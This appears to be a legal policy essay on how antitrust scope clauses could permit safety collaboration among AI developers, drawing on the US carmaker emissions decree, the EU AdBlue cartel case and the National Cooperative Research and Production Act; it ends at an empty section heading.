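# Defining permissible AI safety collaboration by purpose, by topic list and by excluding capability work

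## What a scope clause does and three ways to write one

Companies that build the most advanced AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, compete for customers, staff and computing power, but some also work together on safety. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) lists six ways rivals can do this: test each other's models, tell each other about accidents and near misses, exchange research methods, pool computing power, agree to pause development when a model crosses a danger threshold, and write common technical standards. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models, but only those already public.

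Antitrust law (called competition law outside the United States) regulates agreements between competitors, so a legislature, an enforcement agency or the companies' own lawyers must write down which joint work is allowed. A scope clause is the part of a law, guidance document or contract that does this. A clause that is too narrow leaves useful safety work exposed to lawsuits, while one that is too broad can let a cartel pass off its agreements as safety work.

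### The law behind the clause

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the US antitrust statute of 1890, declares illegal every contract or conspiracy "in restraint of trade or commerce". A violation is a felony, punishable by fines of up to $100 million for a corporation and $1 million for an individual, and by up to ten years in prison (OpenJurist, *15 USC 1*). Only the Justice Department can bring criminal cases, as Felstead (2025) explains in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*. It shares civil enforcement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and state attorneys general and private parties can sue too. A private plaintiff who wins recovers three times the damages plus a lawyer's fee (OpenJurist, *15 USC 15*). A customer or a smaller rival can therefore sue an AI company even if the Justice Department has told the company it has no objection.

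Read literally, Section 1 would outlaw ordinary business, since every contract restrains somebody. Courts therefore sort agreements into two groups. Under the per se rule, a judge condemns certain agreements between competitors, such as fixing prices or dividing up markets, without examining their effects. Under the rule of reason, which covers most other agreements, the judge weighs how much an agreement harms competition against how much it helps.

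The U.S. Supreme Court's *National Collegiate Athletic Assn. v. Alston* (2021), a case about limits on what colleges may give their athletes, sets out the usual order of proof in rule-of-reason cases. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harms competition. If the plaintiff succeeds, the defendants must show that the agreement has some benefit to competition. The plaintiff can still win by showing that the defendants could have achieved the same benefit in a less restrictive way. According to a brief that the Court cited, plaintiffs failed to prove the initial harm in 809 of the 897 rule-of-reason cases that courts had decided since 1977.

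Given those odds, most joint safety research would probably survive a lawsuit, but AI developers cannot count on a court approving it with almost no scrutiny. The Court's example of a venture that needs so little scrutiny had about 6% of its market, so competitors would have taken over any business it gave up. The leading AI developers, acting together, have no comparable group of rivals to take over theirs.

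An agreement to pause is harder to defend. Felstead's 2025 paper considers four versions of a scheme that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023, in which developers stop work on a type of model after one of them finds a dangerous capability. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little antitrust risk. A contract to pause together looks like competitors agreeing to restrict output, which courts ordinarily condemn per se. If each company instead makes a separate commitment to the same outside auditor, its lawyers can at least argue for the rule of reason. If a law orders the pause, companies that comply do not violate antitrust law.

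Uncertainty can lead a cautious company to drop a harmless project because nobody can promise that it is harmless. Schnabel and Crane (2026) argue in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* that a proposed US bill would help remove this deterrent.

Article 101(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between companies that restrict or distort competition, with fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover. Article 101(3) exempts agreements whose efficiencies make up for the restriction, as Hua and Belfield explain in *AI & Antitrust* (2021).

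### Why a safety purpose is no defence

In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether a good motive can protect a company from a lawsuit. The Society's code of ethics forbade its 69,000 members to quote a client any price before the client had chosen an engineer. If the client insisted on comparing prices, the engineer had to withdraw. The government sued in 1972, and the Society answered that price competition would tempt engineers to do inferior work and so endanger the public. The trial court declined to examine whether this was true, and the Supreme Court had to decide whether that was a mistake.

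Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for the majority, held that it was not. The rule of reason, he wrote, covers only an agreement's effect on competition. The Society's defence weakened its case, because the ban could keep engineers from cutting corners only by keeping their fees up. When Congress passed the Act, it decided that competition generally produces better goods as well as cheaper ones, and Stevens listed safety among the qualities that benefit. He called the Society's argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Cars, drugs, food and aircraft parts can all cause serious harm if badly made, so an exception for dangerous products would amount to repealing the statute. An industry that thinks it deserves an exemption must ask Congress, which had already granted them to farm cooperatives, insurers and newspapers, among others.

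All eight justices who took part agreed that the ban was illegal. *Rethinking the Rule of Reason*, a law review article, treats that outcome as unremarkable and attributes the case's importance to its reasoning, which excluded every consideration except the effect on competition. Harry Blackmun and William Rehnquist thought this reasoning went too far. Blackmun wrote that a medical association's minimum standards of competence may reduce the number of doctors and yet be important to the profession. Stevens, writing for the majority, noted that courts had upheld safety-related restraints on marketing that had no anticompetitive effect, and the ruling did not affect decisions that one engineer or one client makes alone.

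The Court held to this position in *Alston*. The NCAA, which governs US college sport, asked the Court to make allowance for the educational aims of amateur athletics. The justices refused, writing that "until Congress says otherwise" the Sherman Act is the only law they have to enforce.

Joint safety work by AI developers is therefore already lawful, and needs no exemption, if it does not harm competition. The participants' sincerity does not make it lawful if it suppresses competition. A judge may consider why companies made an agreement, but only to understand its effect on the market. Under US law, a good purpose protects joint work only if a statute makes purpose the test.

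Hua and Belfield describe AI companies as competing on responsible development. If they are right, an agreement that no company will go beyond a common level of safety itself reduces competition, even when every topic on the agenda is a safety topic. This further difficulty is only implicit in the engineers' case.

### Where the clause sits and who reads it

The force of a scope clause depends on the document that contains it. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* similarly notes that the existing legal avenues for AI safety work offer different degrees of protection and oversight.

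A clause in a federal statute has the most force because it binds judges, agencies and private plaintiffs, and can make lawful what Section 1 would otherwise forbid. Judges usually interpret the clause after someone has sued, and the companies then have to persuade them that the disputed work fell within its wording.

Agencies issue guidance to tell companies how agency staff will treat a kind of conduct. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC issued a joint statement on rivals who share technical information about cyber threats. They considered such sharing "highly unlikely to lead to a reduction in competition", according to Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024). The statement was not binding, so private plaintiffs could still sue. Agencies can also withdraw guidance. These two withdrew their 2000 general guidelines on collaboration in December 2024 and were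 still revising them in July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). A company that wants an answer about one project can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which officials give their view of the plan the company described.

Companies can also write the clause themselves and file it with the government. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, judges apply the rule of reason to joint research ventures. Partners who have notified the agencies of a venture's nature and objectives pay actual rather than triple damages if they lose. Officials read the notice first, and a judge reads it later if a plaintiff claims that the partners went beyond it.

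A contract between developers does not protect them from antitrust law. Its scope clause is mainly for the participants. Their engineers need to know what they may discuss with a rival, and their lawyers need to know when to stop a meeting. If the partners have a dispute, an arbitrator or a judge interprets the clause. An antitrust enforcer treats it as evidence, but regulators who review AI collaborations will also look for the business rationale in internal records, according to PYMNTS's *Regulators Target the Fine Print Behind AI Power Plays*.

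### Purpose, topic and capability

A purpose-based definition permits joint work because of its aim, such as reducing a severe risk. A current example is the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, a US bill of July 2026. According to the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), it would let companies acting in good faith share information about an AI security risk if they did so "for the exclusive purpose" of preventing, investigating or reducing it. Applying such a clause requires establishing the companies' motive, because the same exchange can be lawful or unlawful depending on why they made it. For example, two companies might exchange a list of suspicious customer accounts to stop an attack or to deny a new competitor access.

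A topic list permits collaboration only on the subjects it names. A clause might read: "The parties may work together on tests for dangerous capabilities, reports of safety incidents and technical standards for evaluation, and on no other subject." Felstead's six forms of collaboration could serve as a first draft of the list. The reader can check the work against the list without considering motive, at least until someone disputes what "safety incident" means. But collaboration on a listed subject can still restrain trade, as a joint pause would.

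A capability exclusion specifies which work is forbidden and permits the rest: "The parties may work together on any research except research that is likely to make AI models more capable in general." Motive is again irrelevant. The reader has to predict how a piece of research will affect future models, a technical question on which the researchers themselves may disagree.

A capability exclusion is easily confused with a conduct exclusion, which bars commercial behaviour whatever the research subject: "The parties shall not exchange information about prices, output or business plans." Brookings recommends a limit of this kind for AI, under which companies would cooperate on safety without sharing prices or business plans. If two developers jointly invent a cheaper way to train large models and never mention a price or a release date, they break the capability exclusion but respect the conduct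 exclusion. If they instead agree to hold back their next models for six months, the capability exclusion doesn't stop them, because no model becomes more capable, but they have agreed on output, which a conduct exclusion is meant to prevent.

A capability exclusion also depends on people being able to tell safety work from capability work. Often they cannot, because a model that reliably does what people want is both safer and more useful. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model towards the answers that people prefer. Researchers interested in keeping AI under human control helped develop the method in 2017. OpenAI later used it to turn a program that continued text into ChatGPT, an assistant that followed instructions and became one of the fastest-growing products in the industry. A lawyer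 could have argued either that a capability exclusion in a 2017 contract barred that research or that it allowed it.

Drafters can combine these techniques. A purpose-based statute may name the risks it covers and so include a short topic list. Drafters can also add a conduct exclusion to any of the three kinds of clause.

### Four ways a clause can fail

Pretext is the use of a permitted label to disguise an agreement whose real aim is to reduce competition. One of the unnamed antitrust experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. A scope clause can't stop people from lying about what they are doing, but its wording affects how hard the lie is to expose, and in particular whether an outsider can expose it without proving what executives were thinking.

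Scope drift happens when honest joint work gradually moves into matters the clause was not meant to cover. Engineers from two companies might begin by comparing defences against misuse, then discuss which features of the next model will need defending, and after a year find that each side knows the other's release plans. A speaker quoted by PYMNTS thought the potentially risky restraints were those that were defensible when a venture began but "became stale over time". He advised companies to tie each restraint to a stated purpose and review it regularly.

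A clause can also become outdated when the technology changes and the wording no longer fits the risks or the research, even if the participants do exactly what they did before. Another of the Chamber's experts feared that Congress would write rules that new technology soon made obsolete, and preferred guidance because agencies can amend or withdraw it more easily. But companies planning several years of joint work can rely less on guidance, because the next set of officials may withdraw it.

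The same vague phrase in a scope clause can cause disputes among the participants and with enforcers. Among participants, one developer may refuse to hand over test results because they would reveal how its next model works, while its partner insists that the contract covers them. The likely result is delay or a partner leaving. Disputes with enforcers are about legality. The companies describe a joint decision as a safety measure, the Justice Department calls it a restriction of output, and private plaintiffs may then sue for triple damages.

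## Carmakers' joint work on emissions: 1969 and 2021

Antitrust enforcers have twice accused carmakers of using joint work on cleaner exhausts to avoid competing over them. The US Justice Department sued the American industry in 1969, and the European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, fined two German groups in 2021. In both cases the joint work could benefit the public, and at least part of it was lawful. The cases can therefore be used to test whether a purpose-based definition, a topic list or an exclusion would have caught the harmful agreements, and how early.

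### The American programme

In the early 1950s researchers found that car exhaust contributed to the smog over Los Angeles, and California officials urged the manufacturers to reduce it. General Motors' *Brief in Opposition to Motion for Leave to File Complaint* (1970), which the other defendants joined, gives the industry's account of what followed. No company had a normal commercial reason to go first, because a pollution device raised a car's cost and affected its engine without making the car easier to sell. The companies therefore set up a joint programme to measure emissions, develop devices and work out how to test them. In 1955 they signed a royalty-free cross-licence that let each company use the others' pollution-control patents.

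The cross-licence also required them to exchange all technical data about the licensed devices through their trade body, the Automobile Manufacturers Association. Judge Manuel Real (1973) wrote in *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* that the committee running the exchange was where they later agreed that no company would publish its development data, or offer a finished device to the public, without the consent of every other company.

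The Justice Department first took the carmakers' joint work on emissions to a grand jury, which sat for eighteen months and indicted nobody, according to *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, 1970). In January 1969 the department instead filed a civil suit against General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and the Automobile Manufacturers Association. It alleged that since 1953 they had conspired to "eliminate all competition among themselves" at every stage of work on pollution controls, from research to installation in cars, and that they had stopped competing to buy patents from outsiders.

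Fifteen states sued the same companies the next year in much the same words. The State of Washington's *Motion for Leave to File Complaint and Complaint* (1970) alleges that the companies agreed to install emission controls only on a uniform date, and that at least three times they agreed to try to delay installation. One delay involved positive crankcase ventilation, which feeds gases that leak past the pistons back into the engine to burn. According to the complaint, the companies could have fitted it nationwide on 1962 models, and some were willing to, but in 1961 they agreed to wait for the 1963 models. In late 1962 and 1963 they agreed to hold back an improved version that California's pollution board had indicated it would require. The complaint also alleges that they agreed to limit publicity about their research.

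Under the patent terms, the companies jointly appraised outside inventors' patents, and an inventor who licensed a patent to one company had to offer the others equally good terms. Inventors therefore could not get a better deal by making the carmakers compete. Time's *Autos* reported that the government also alleged that the carmakers adopted one set of controls only because outside companies had developed similar devices.

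The carmakers denied wrongdoing. General Motors noted in its brief that they had voluntarily fitted crankcase controls in California from 1960, before the state required any. Chrysler told Time that the charges would "inevitably inhibit" joint work on pollution. General Motors later made the same complaint in its brief, arguing that once the government had sued, engineers who kept cooperating risked accusations of knowingly breaking the law, and possibly prosecution.

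No court ever decided who was right. After eight months of negotiation, the companies accepted a consent decree, a court order that both sides agree to without a trial, and admitted nothing. The judge who approved it in October 1969 called the government's theory "novel and unadjudicated". When the suits by states and cities reached Judge Real, the plaintiffs conceded that they would not try to prove any specific delay in developing the devices. He assumed for the sake of argument that the companies had agreed to delay installing them, but still dismissed the claims because smog was a nuisance for which the antitrust laws provided no remedy. He added that the cross-licence itself was not illegal.

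### What the decree prohibited

The State of Washington's *Plaintiffs' Brief in Support of Motion for Leave to File Complaint* (1970) reprints the decree. The decree's main clause barred the companies from conspiring to limit the development, manufacture, installation or sale of pollution controls. The more specific rules that followed distinguished between subjects and listed forbidden conduct.

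The boundary ran between basic and applied research. The companies could no longer agree to exchange "restricted information", which meant unpublished, confidential material about applied research on the devices or about their development, manufacture, sale or installation. Three kinds of information stayed free:

- basic research into where emissions come from, what they do and how in theory to control them;
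- equipment and methods for testing devices;
- data for or from tests on production prototypes at an advanced stage, if the companies exchanged it only for that purpose.

The conduct rules applied regardless of the research topic. The companies could not agree to delay installation or otherwise restrict one another's choice of date. They could not agree to limit publicity, appraise outsiders' patents jointly, or demand that inventors offer all of them equal terms. They also could not cross-license patents they had not yet acquired. The decree required them to leave the 1955 agreement and license the patents covered by that agreement to anyone, royalty-free.

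One rule limited what the companies could jointly tell regulators. They could still file joint statements on an agency's legal authority, the drafting of a standard, the scientific need for it or the test procedures. They could not jointly discuss whether or when they could meet a standard unless the agency had given written permission. If the whole industry gives a regulator one agreed deadline, the regulator cannot tell whether one manufacturer could be ready sooner.

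The decree also allowed the companies to do something it otherwise forbade if they submitted the agreement in writing to the Justice Department and the department consented.

The decree's limits on subject matter did not last. The bans on exchanging restricted information and on joint statements were due to expire after ten years unless the government asked to extend them. In 1981 the court cancelled an agreement not to renew them because the department and the companies had skipped a procedure that Congress required, as Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (1982) records. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Modified Final Judgment* (1982) then dropped both bans and expressly allowed lawful joint research and development. It also allowed agreements about publicity and outsiders' patents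 if the companies filed copies with the department. The bans on agreeing to delay and on agreeing not to file individual statements stayed for the decree's last five years.

The rule about subjects therefore became outdated sooner than the rule about delay. Officials may simply have become more open to joint research by 1982. But a line between basic and applied work is also hard to maintain once the basic questions are answered and most of the remaining work is applied.

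### The German technical meetings

Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides, which harm people's lungs. Selective catalytic reduction (SCR) removes most of them by injecting a urea solution, sold as AdBlue, into the exhaust. Portolano Cavallo's *For the first time the European Commission fines car manufacturers for collusion* explains that the size of the AdBlue tank and the rate of consumption determine how far the car can go before the driver has to refill it, and that drivers care about this because they see AdBlue as an unnecessary cost.

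Engineers from Daimler, BMW, Volkswagen, Audi and Porsche met regularly as the "circle of five". They discussed how to develop SCR to meet EU emission standards, which was a legitimate subject. According to the European Commission's *Case AT.40178* (2021), from 25 June 2009 to 1 October 2014 they also coordinated the sizes of their AdBlue tanks and the distances between refills, and exchanged their assumptions about average AdBlue consumption.

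Together, AdBlue tank size, range and consumption limit how clean a car can be. Cleaning the exhaust more thoroughly uses more AdBlue, which requires a larger tank or more frequent refills. A carmaker that knows its rivals' figures can estimate how much cleaning they plan to do. In a passage that DieselNet quotes, the Commission found that the companies had "removed the uncertainty" about whether any of them would go beyond the legal requirements. Each could then stop near the legal limit without fearing that a rival would advertise a cleaner car. According to DW's *EU fines German carmakers over alleged cartel activities* (2021), Margrethe Vestager, the EU's competition commissioner, told reporters that the companies had the technology to do better than the law required and had colluded to limit its use.

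EUbusiness' *EU fines Daimler, VW EUR 875m for colluding on emissions cleaning* (2021) reported that the Commission treated this as an infringement by object, meaning an agreement so likely to harm competition that the enforcer need not prove any actual effect. BMW objected in *Antitrust investigation against automotive manufacturers* (2021) that the talks had no influence on its products and that it had taken its own approach to exhaust treatment from the start. Even if that is true, it is no defence to an infringement by object. BMW also settled, and CleanTechnica's *European Commission Fines Car Manufacturers €875 Million For Antitrust Violations* notes that companies settling a cartel case with the Commission acknowledge that they took part and are liable.

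The fines totalled about €875 million. Daimler avoided a fine of about €727 million by reporting the cartel, according to Reed Smith's *EC imposes €875 million cartel fine on car manufacturers* (2021). The Volkswagen group, which owns Audi and Porsche, paid €502.3 million after reductions of 45% for cooperating and 10% for settling. BMW paid €372.8 million after a 10% reduction for settling. The Commission also cut every fine by 20% because, although EU law already prohibited competitors from limiting technical development, it had never before condemned a cartel on that ground alone, without price fixing or market sharing.

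In April 2019 the European Commission accused the companies of colluding on SCR from 2006 and on particle filters for petrol cars from 2009, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Uncharted legal territory*. It later dropped the filter charge for lack of evidence, as Ashurst reported.

### Eight kinds of joint work that raised no concern

On the day of the decision, Olivier Guersent, the head of the Commission's competition department, sent a letter about the rest of the companies' work on SCR. He listed eight activities that the department saw no reason to investigate further and explained why for each.

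| Joint activity | Why the department had no concern |
|---|---|
| Software platform for dosing AdBlue | Each carmaker supplies its own data for each model |
| Focusing joint development on liquid SCR systems | Each remains free to develop and sell other ways of removing nitrogen oxides |
| Standard filler neck | Drivers can use any bottle or pump, which saves money |
| Shared requirements for SCR parts | They set minimum quality, and each carmaker can demand more |
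| Quality standards for AdBlue | Producers can make one product that suits every car with liquid SCR |
| Warnings to refill in time | Buyers do not appear to choose cars by their warnings, and common ones help drivers who change cars |
| Planning a supply network for AdBlue | Carmakers need one to sell the cars, but may share demand data only in anonymised, aggregated form |
| Common position on future emissions laws | Carmakers may use it only to influence legislation, never to coordinate what they do in the market |

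The letter permits some work and forbids other work on the same equipment. The companies could standardise the neck of the AdBlue tank but not coordinate the tank's size. They could pool anonymised figures to estimate how much AdBlue drivers would need, but could not tell one another how much they expected their own cars to use. Separating lawful from unlawful work by subject alone would have required very fine distinctions.

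Two reasons recur in the letter: each company stays free to do something different or better, and the joint choice does not appear to make the system clean less effectively. Neither reason concerns the subject of the work. A contract that copied only the left-hand column of the table would let companies agree on shared requirements for parts and then promise one another not to exceed them.

The American decree and the European letter treated lobbying differently. The decree initially barred joint statements about what the industry could achieve and by when, while the letter allowed a common position as long as the companies did not use it to coordinate their conduct. The European approach is easier for companies to comply with, but it does less to protect regulators from companies that agree to understate what they can do.

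The letter also came almost seven years after the conduct had ended, so the companies could not have consulted it in 2009. It stated that it gave only the department's views and was not a Commission decision.

### How the three kinds of clause would have performed

If the 1955 agreement had said that "the parties may work together for the purpose of reducing air pollution from motor vehicles", it would have allowed the cross-licence and the exchange of data. It would have excluded the alleged agreement of 1961, because postponing a device that is ready does nothing to reduce pollution. This purpose clause would have applied as soon as the companies agreed to wait, but an outsider would have had trouble enforcing it. The companies could have said that a common date gave them time to make the device reliable, and only their internal papers could have shown otherwise. The government sued about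 eight years after the alleged agreement, using evidence from a long grand jury investigation.

In the German case, the result depends on how the drafter describes the purpose. The unlawful agreement passes if the purpose is "to meet EU emission standards", because a tank just large enough to meet them serves that purpose, but it fails if the purpose is "to reduce emissions as far as the technology allows". A purpose that refers to a legal minimum can therefore allow an agreement to do no more than that minimum.

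A topic list that permitted research and testing but not discussion of installation dates would have caught the American delay without any inquiry into motive. A lawyer at the meeting could have objected as soon as somebody proposed a date. But the list would have missed a subtler problem. The government alleged that the companies had agreed to do all their research on a non-competitive basis. If companies share every discovery on a permitted subject, none of them gains a lead by making one. This risk is evidently why the decree restricted the exchange of applied research as well as agreements about dates.

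A list that permitted "SCR systems" would have allowed the German companies' tank agreement, since the tank is part of the system. A list as detailed as Guersent's table would have excluded it on the first day, in June 2009. But Guersent wrote his list after investigators had spent years learning which details mattered to competition. An engineer listing permitted topics in 2009 could easily have included "tank dimensions" along with "filler neck".

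The closest equivalent to a capability exclusion for carmakers would be a ban on joint work that makes cars better in general, such as improving their engines. It would not have prohibited either agreement, because both held back improvements. It could also have blocked useful work. Judge Real noted that Chrysler insisted on reducing pollution by modifying the engine, while the joint programme looked for devices to add to it. The ban would have stopped Chrysler's rivals from working with it on engine modifications, even though the aim was cleaner air.

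Excluding specific conduct works better, but only if the exclusions name the right conduct. The decree's ban on agreeing to delay installation would have covered the 1961 agreement as soon as the companies made it. A conventional list of prices, output and customers would have missed the German agreement, which concerned none of them. Few lawyers in 2009 would have thought to add technical development to the list, because the Commission had never before based a cartel decision on it alone. A clause such as "No party may agree with another how far its products will exceed a legal requirement, or when it will introduce an improvement" would have covered both agreements from the start. A reader could have applied it without judging motives or knowing much chemistry.

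### Pretext or drift?

In the American case, the two sides disagreed about whether the joint programme began as a pretext. The government implied that it did by dating the conspiracy from 1953, two years before the cross-licence. The companies said they had started the programme because California officials asked them to act. Judge Real's opinion partly supports each version. He wrote that the carmakers had acted "somewhat reluctantly" and that individual companies often used the cross-licence for selfish ends, but he found nothing illegal in the document itself. Without a trial, it is impossible to tell which version is right. The requirement that every company agree before a device went on sale fits either one, since it could have been meant to prevent a premature launch or to give each company a veto.

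The German case looks more like scope drift. The companies had a real engineering problem and a legal deadline, and the competition department found nothing to pursue in eight areas of their cooperation. Vestager also presented the case as legitimate technical cooperation gone wrong, according to Autovista24's *Emissions-cartel manufacturers fined by European Commission* (2021). Engineers designing the same kind of system would naturally discuss tank sizes and refill distances. The discussion became unlawful when it let each company predict how much the others would clean their exhaust.

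A clause that clearly puts tank size off limits will probably stop an honest team that is drifting, but a team that wants to collude will move the conversation elsewhere, and enforcement then depends on somebody confessing. Daimler's report exposed the SCR cartel. In a later case about recycling old vehicles, the Commission fined 15 carmakers and their European association around €458 million. Recycling Magazine's *Commission fines car manufacturers over end-of-life vehicles recycling cartel* reports that Mercedes-Benz had revealed that cartel too.

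### Where the comparison with AI stops

According to the enforcers, the carmakers agreed to hold back cleaner technology. Protecting competition therefore also served clean air, and the enforcers did not have to choose between the two. The closest parallel in AI would be an agreement that no developer will test its models more thoroughly than the others, or publish a safety finding without the others' consent. Both cases are strong warnings against such an agreement.

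The two car cases are a much less useful guide to agreements between AI developers to hold back a product because it may be dangerous. Such an agreement reduces competition but may also reduce harm, and neither case required anyone to weigh those effects against each other. The decree's ban on agreed delay was plainly good for the public because the delayed product was a pollution control. Copied word for word into a contract between AI developers, the ban would sensibly forbid them to agree to delay a safeguard, but if its wording were extended to cover the models themselves, it would also forbid a joint pause.

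In the German case, EU law set numerical limits on nitrogen oxides, so the Commission could define the lost competition as competition to clean emissions more than those limits required. AI developers often have no comparable legal standard for how much testing a model needs. Without one, it is harder to distinguish an agreement on a minimum that each developer may exceed from an understanding that none will exceed it.

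## Research-venture laws that list activities and exclude commercial conduct

In 1984, two years after a court lifted the American carmakers' limits on joint research, Congress passed a law to protect joint research in every industry. Felstead recounts that its supporters argued that the threat of antitrust suits was holding back American technology. In 1993, Congress extended the law to joint production and renamed it the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. Congress also conceded that year that companies might have been mistaken in thinking antitrust law hostile to joint innovation. It extended the law to standards bodies in 2004.

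AI developers can use the Act without new legislation because its scope clause lists activities, such as experimenting and testing, rather than subjects, such as car emissions or AI safety. The Act then excludes the commercial conduct that Congress did not want to protect.

### The activities the Act covers

The Act protects a "joint venture". The US Code's *Title 15* (2022) defines this as any group of activities that two or more persons undertake for one or more of the following purposes:

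- theoretical analysis, experiments or the systematic study of observable facts;
- developing or testing basic engineering techniques;
- putting scientific findings into practical form for experiment or demonstration, which includes making and testing models and prototypes;
- producing a product, process or service;
- testing in connection with that production;
- collecting, exchanging and analysing research or production information.

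"Purpose" here means the kind of work, not the reason for doing it. The Act would cover two AI developers who jointly test whether their models would help someone build a biological weapon, because that work is experimentation. For the same reason, it would cover two developers who experiment together to find a cheaper way of training more powerful models. If anything, the second project is closer to Congress's stated aims in 1993, which were to promote innovation, facilitate trade and make the United States more competitive. A judge applying the Act does not have to decide whether research such as reinforcement learning from human feedback counts as safety work or capability work.

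Felstead thinks the Act would probably cover developers who jointly design and test red-teaming methods (ways of deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses) or who exchange benchmarks for a model's robustness. He relies on the Act's wording about producing and testing "models". Congress presumably meant trial versions of machines, but the wording happens to fit AI too, and "experimentation" would cover the work anyway.

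The list's boundary between research and production could trouble AI developers. Two developers that build a model together only to try out safety methods are doing research, but if they later sell access to it, they are producing a service and face stricter conditions, even if their engineers do nothing new. According to the Department of Justice's *Filing a Notification Under the NCRPA*, a production venture can file for protection only if its main facilities are in the United States. Whoever controls each party must also be American or come from a country whose antitrust law treats American companies as favorably as its own.

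### The conduct it excludes

The second half of the definition removes eight kinds of conduct, most of them with an exception.

| Excluded conduct | Exception |
|---|---|
| Exchanging information on costs, sales, profits, prices, marketing or distribution | Information reasonably required for the venture's purpose |
| Agreements about how a party markets, distributes or provides any product or service | Sharing out the venture's own products among the parties, and licensing its inventions |
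| Limits on a party's other research, or on selling or sharing outside inventions | Limits reasonably required to protect proprietary information or the venture's results |
| Dividing a market with a competitor | None |
| Exchanging information on production outside the venture | Information reasonably required for the venture's purpose |
| Agreements about production outside the venture | None |
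| Using existing facilities for the venture's production | Production of a new product or technology |
| Other limits on what a party does, alone or with others | Limits reasonably required for the venture's purpose |

Excluded conduct falls outside the definition of a joint venture, so ordinary antitrust law applies to it, including the per se rule. The exclusion does not make the conduct automatically illegal, and the rest of the venture keeps its protection.

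The words "reasonably required" make the venture's purpose matter after all. Developers who test each other's unreleased models may need to know roughly when each model will be ready so that they can schedule the tests, while developers who study models already on the market don't need this information. A judge would have to compare the information exchanged with the work, which is easier than establishing what executives had in mind. But a broader purpose can justify exchanging more information.

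The exclusion for production would have covered the German carmakers' agreement on the size of AdBlue tanks. It applies to any agreement "restricting, requiring, or otherwise involving" production outside the venture, and a promise about tank size involves the cars each company builds. Read literally, it also covers their agreement on a standard filler neck, which European officials considered harmless.

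AI developers would face the same difficulty with agreements much less restrictive than a pause. Suppose they design a safety test together and promise one another not to release any model that fails it. The Act covers the design of the test but not the promise, because the promise restricts how each company provides its own service. Yet many people would regard the promise as the purpose of the test.

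### What a venture gains and what it must file

The Act's main protection, which applies automatically, is that a judge in any federal or state antitrust case must apply the rule of reason to the conduct of a person "making or performing a contract" to carry out a joint venture. The judge must consider effects on competition in research and development as well as in the sale of products. But the only factors the Act requires the judge to consider are those that affect competition, so a safety purpose is still no defence, as the engineers' case held.

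The rules on legal fees also apply automatically. A defendant who wins can recover its lawyer's fees only if the claim, or the way the plaintiff pursued it, was frivolous, unreasonable, without foundation or in bad faith.

Under the US Code's *Title 15*, the limit to actual instead of triple damages covers only conduct "within the scope of a notification". To qualify, the partners send a letter to the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing a written agreement. The letter names the parties and describes the venture's nature and objectives. The partners also supply a draft notice for the Federal Register, the US government's official journal.

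The government then has 30 days to publish a notice that names the parties and describes their planned activity "in general terms". The rest of the filing stays confidential. The limit on damages takes effect on publication, or after 30 days if the notice is late. Officials do not approve the venture or decide whether it is good for competition. The partners must file again within 90 days if their membership or objectives change.

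The notification is therefore a second scope clause, which the companies write themselves. If they describe their work too narrowly, a plaintiff can argue that a later project fell outside the description and claim triple damages. A careful lawyer will therefore describe the work broadly, since the procedure does not penalise a broad description at the time of filing.

### Why an agreed pause falls outside

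A joint pause falls under several of the exclusions. An agreement not to release a finished model restricts how each developer provides a service, and an agreement not to train a new one restricts production. An agreement to stop related research limits each party's other research, which the Act permits only to protect proprietary information or the venture's results, not to prevent harm. The last exclusion in the table allows limits that the venture's purpose reasonably requires, but it does not override the stricter rules on marketing, production and other research.

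Developers training a single model together could agree to stop, because the exclusion for production does not apply to the venture's own product, but they could not use the Act to protect a promise about models they train separately. This problem predates the later amendments, since the 1984 version already excluded agreements restricting production or marketing.

Felstead proposes that Congress amend the Act to make an exception for pauses. Developers could agree to restrict output if the restriction was "demonstrably linked" to reducing a risk and came from a transparent, time-limited and reviewable process. A newly discovered vulnerability or an unexpected capability might justify a pause. He would limit the exception to narrowly defined triggers to prevent abuse.

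Such an exception would make the reason for an agreement matter in a law otherwise based on activities and conduct. The trigger and the time limit are its best safeguards against pretext, because an outsider could check whether the model had failed the named test and whether the pause had ended on time. The "demonstrably linked" requirement is weaker, since developers who wanted to delay a price war could probably find some risk to cite.

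The exception would also protect developers less than it appears to. Felstead directs it at the ban on output restrictions, but a pause in research also breaks the rule against limiting a party's other research, so Congress would have to amend more than one paragraph. Even if Congress brought pauses within the definition of a joint venture, developers could still lose in court, because a judge applying the rule of reason could not count the harm that the pause prevented. To protect them fully, Congress would have to make qualifying pauses lawful or tell judges to weigh safety.

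Felstead himself also objects that the Act guarantees the rule of reason only to someone making or performing a contract, even though its definition of a joint venture seems broad enough to include informal cooperation. If an engineer discovers a dangerous flaw and phones a rival that has the same flaw, there may be no contract for the Act to protect. The 2015 exemption for sharing information about cybersecurity threats does not require a contract. AI developers could reduce the problem by signing a general agreement in advance, but they would have to foresee what kinds of emergency it should cover.

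The 2004 amendment offers another possible route. Its exclusions for standards bodies cover prices, the division of markets and needless exchanges of commercial information, but not restrictions on production. Felstead suggests further research on whether an outside auditor that tells developers when to pause could qualify as a standards body. The auditor would have to use an open and balanced process, with consensus decisions and a right of appeal. Even if the auditor qualified, the route looks unpromising, because the Act protects the standards body but expressly leaves out the companies that take part in it, which would include the developers who paused.

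### How notified ventures describe their work

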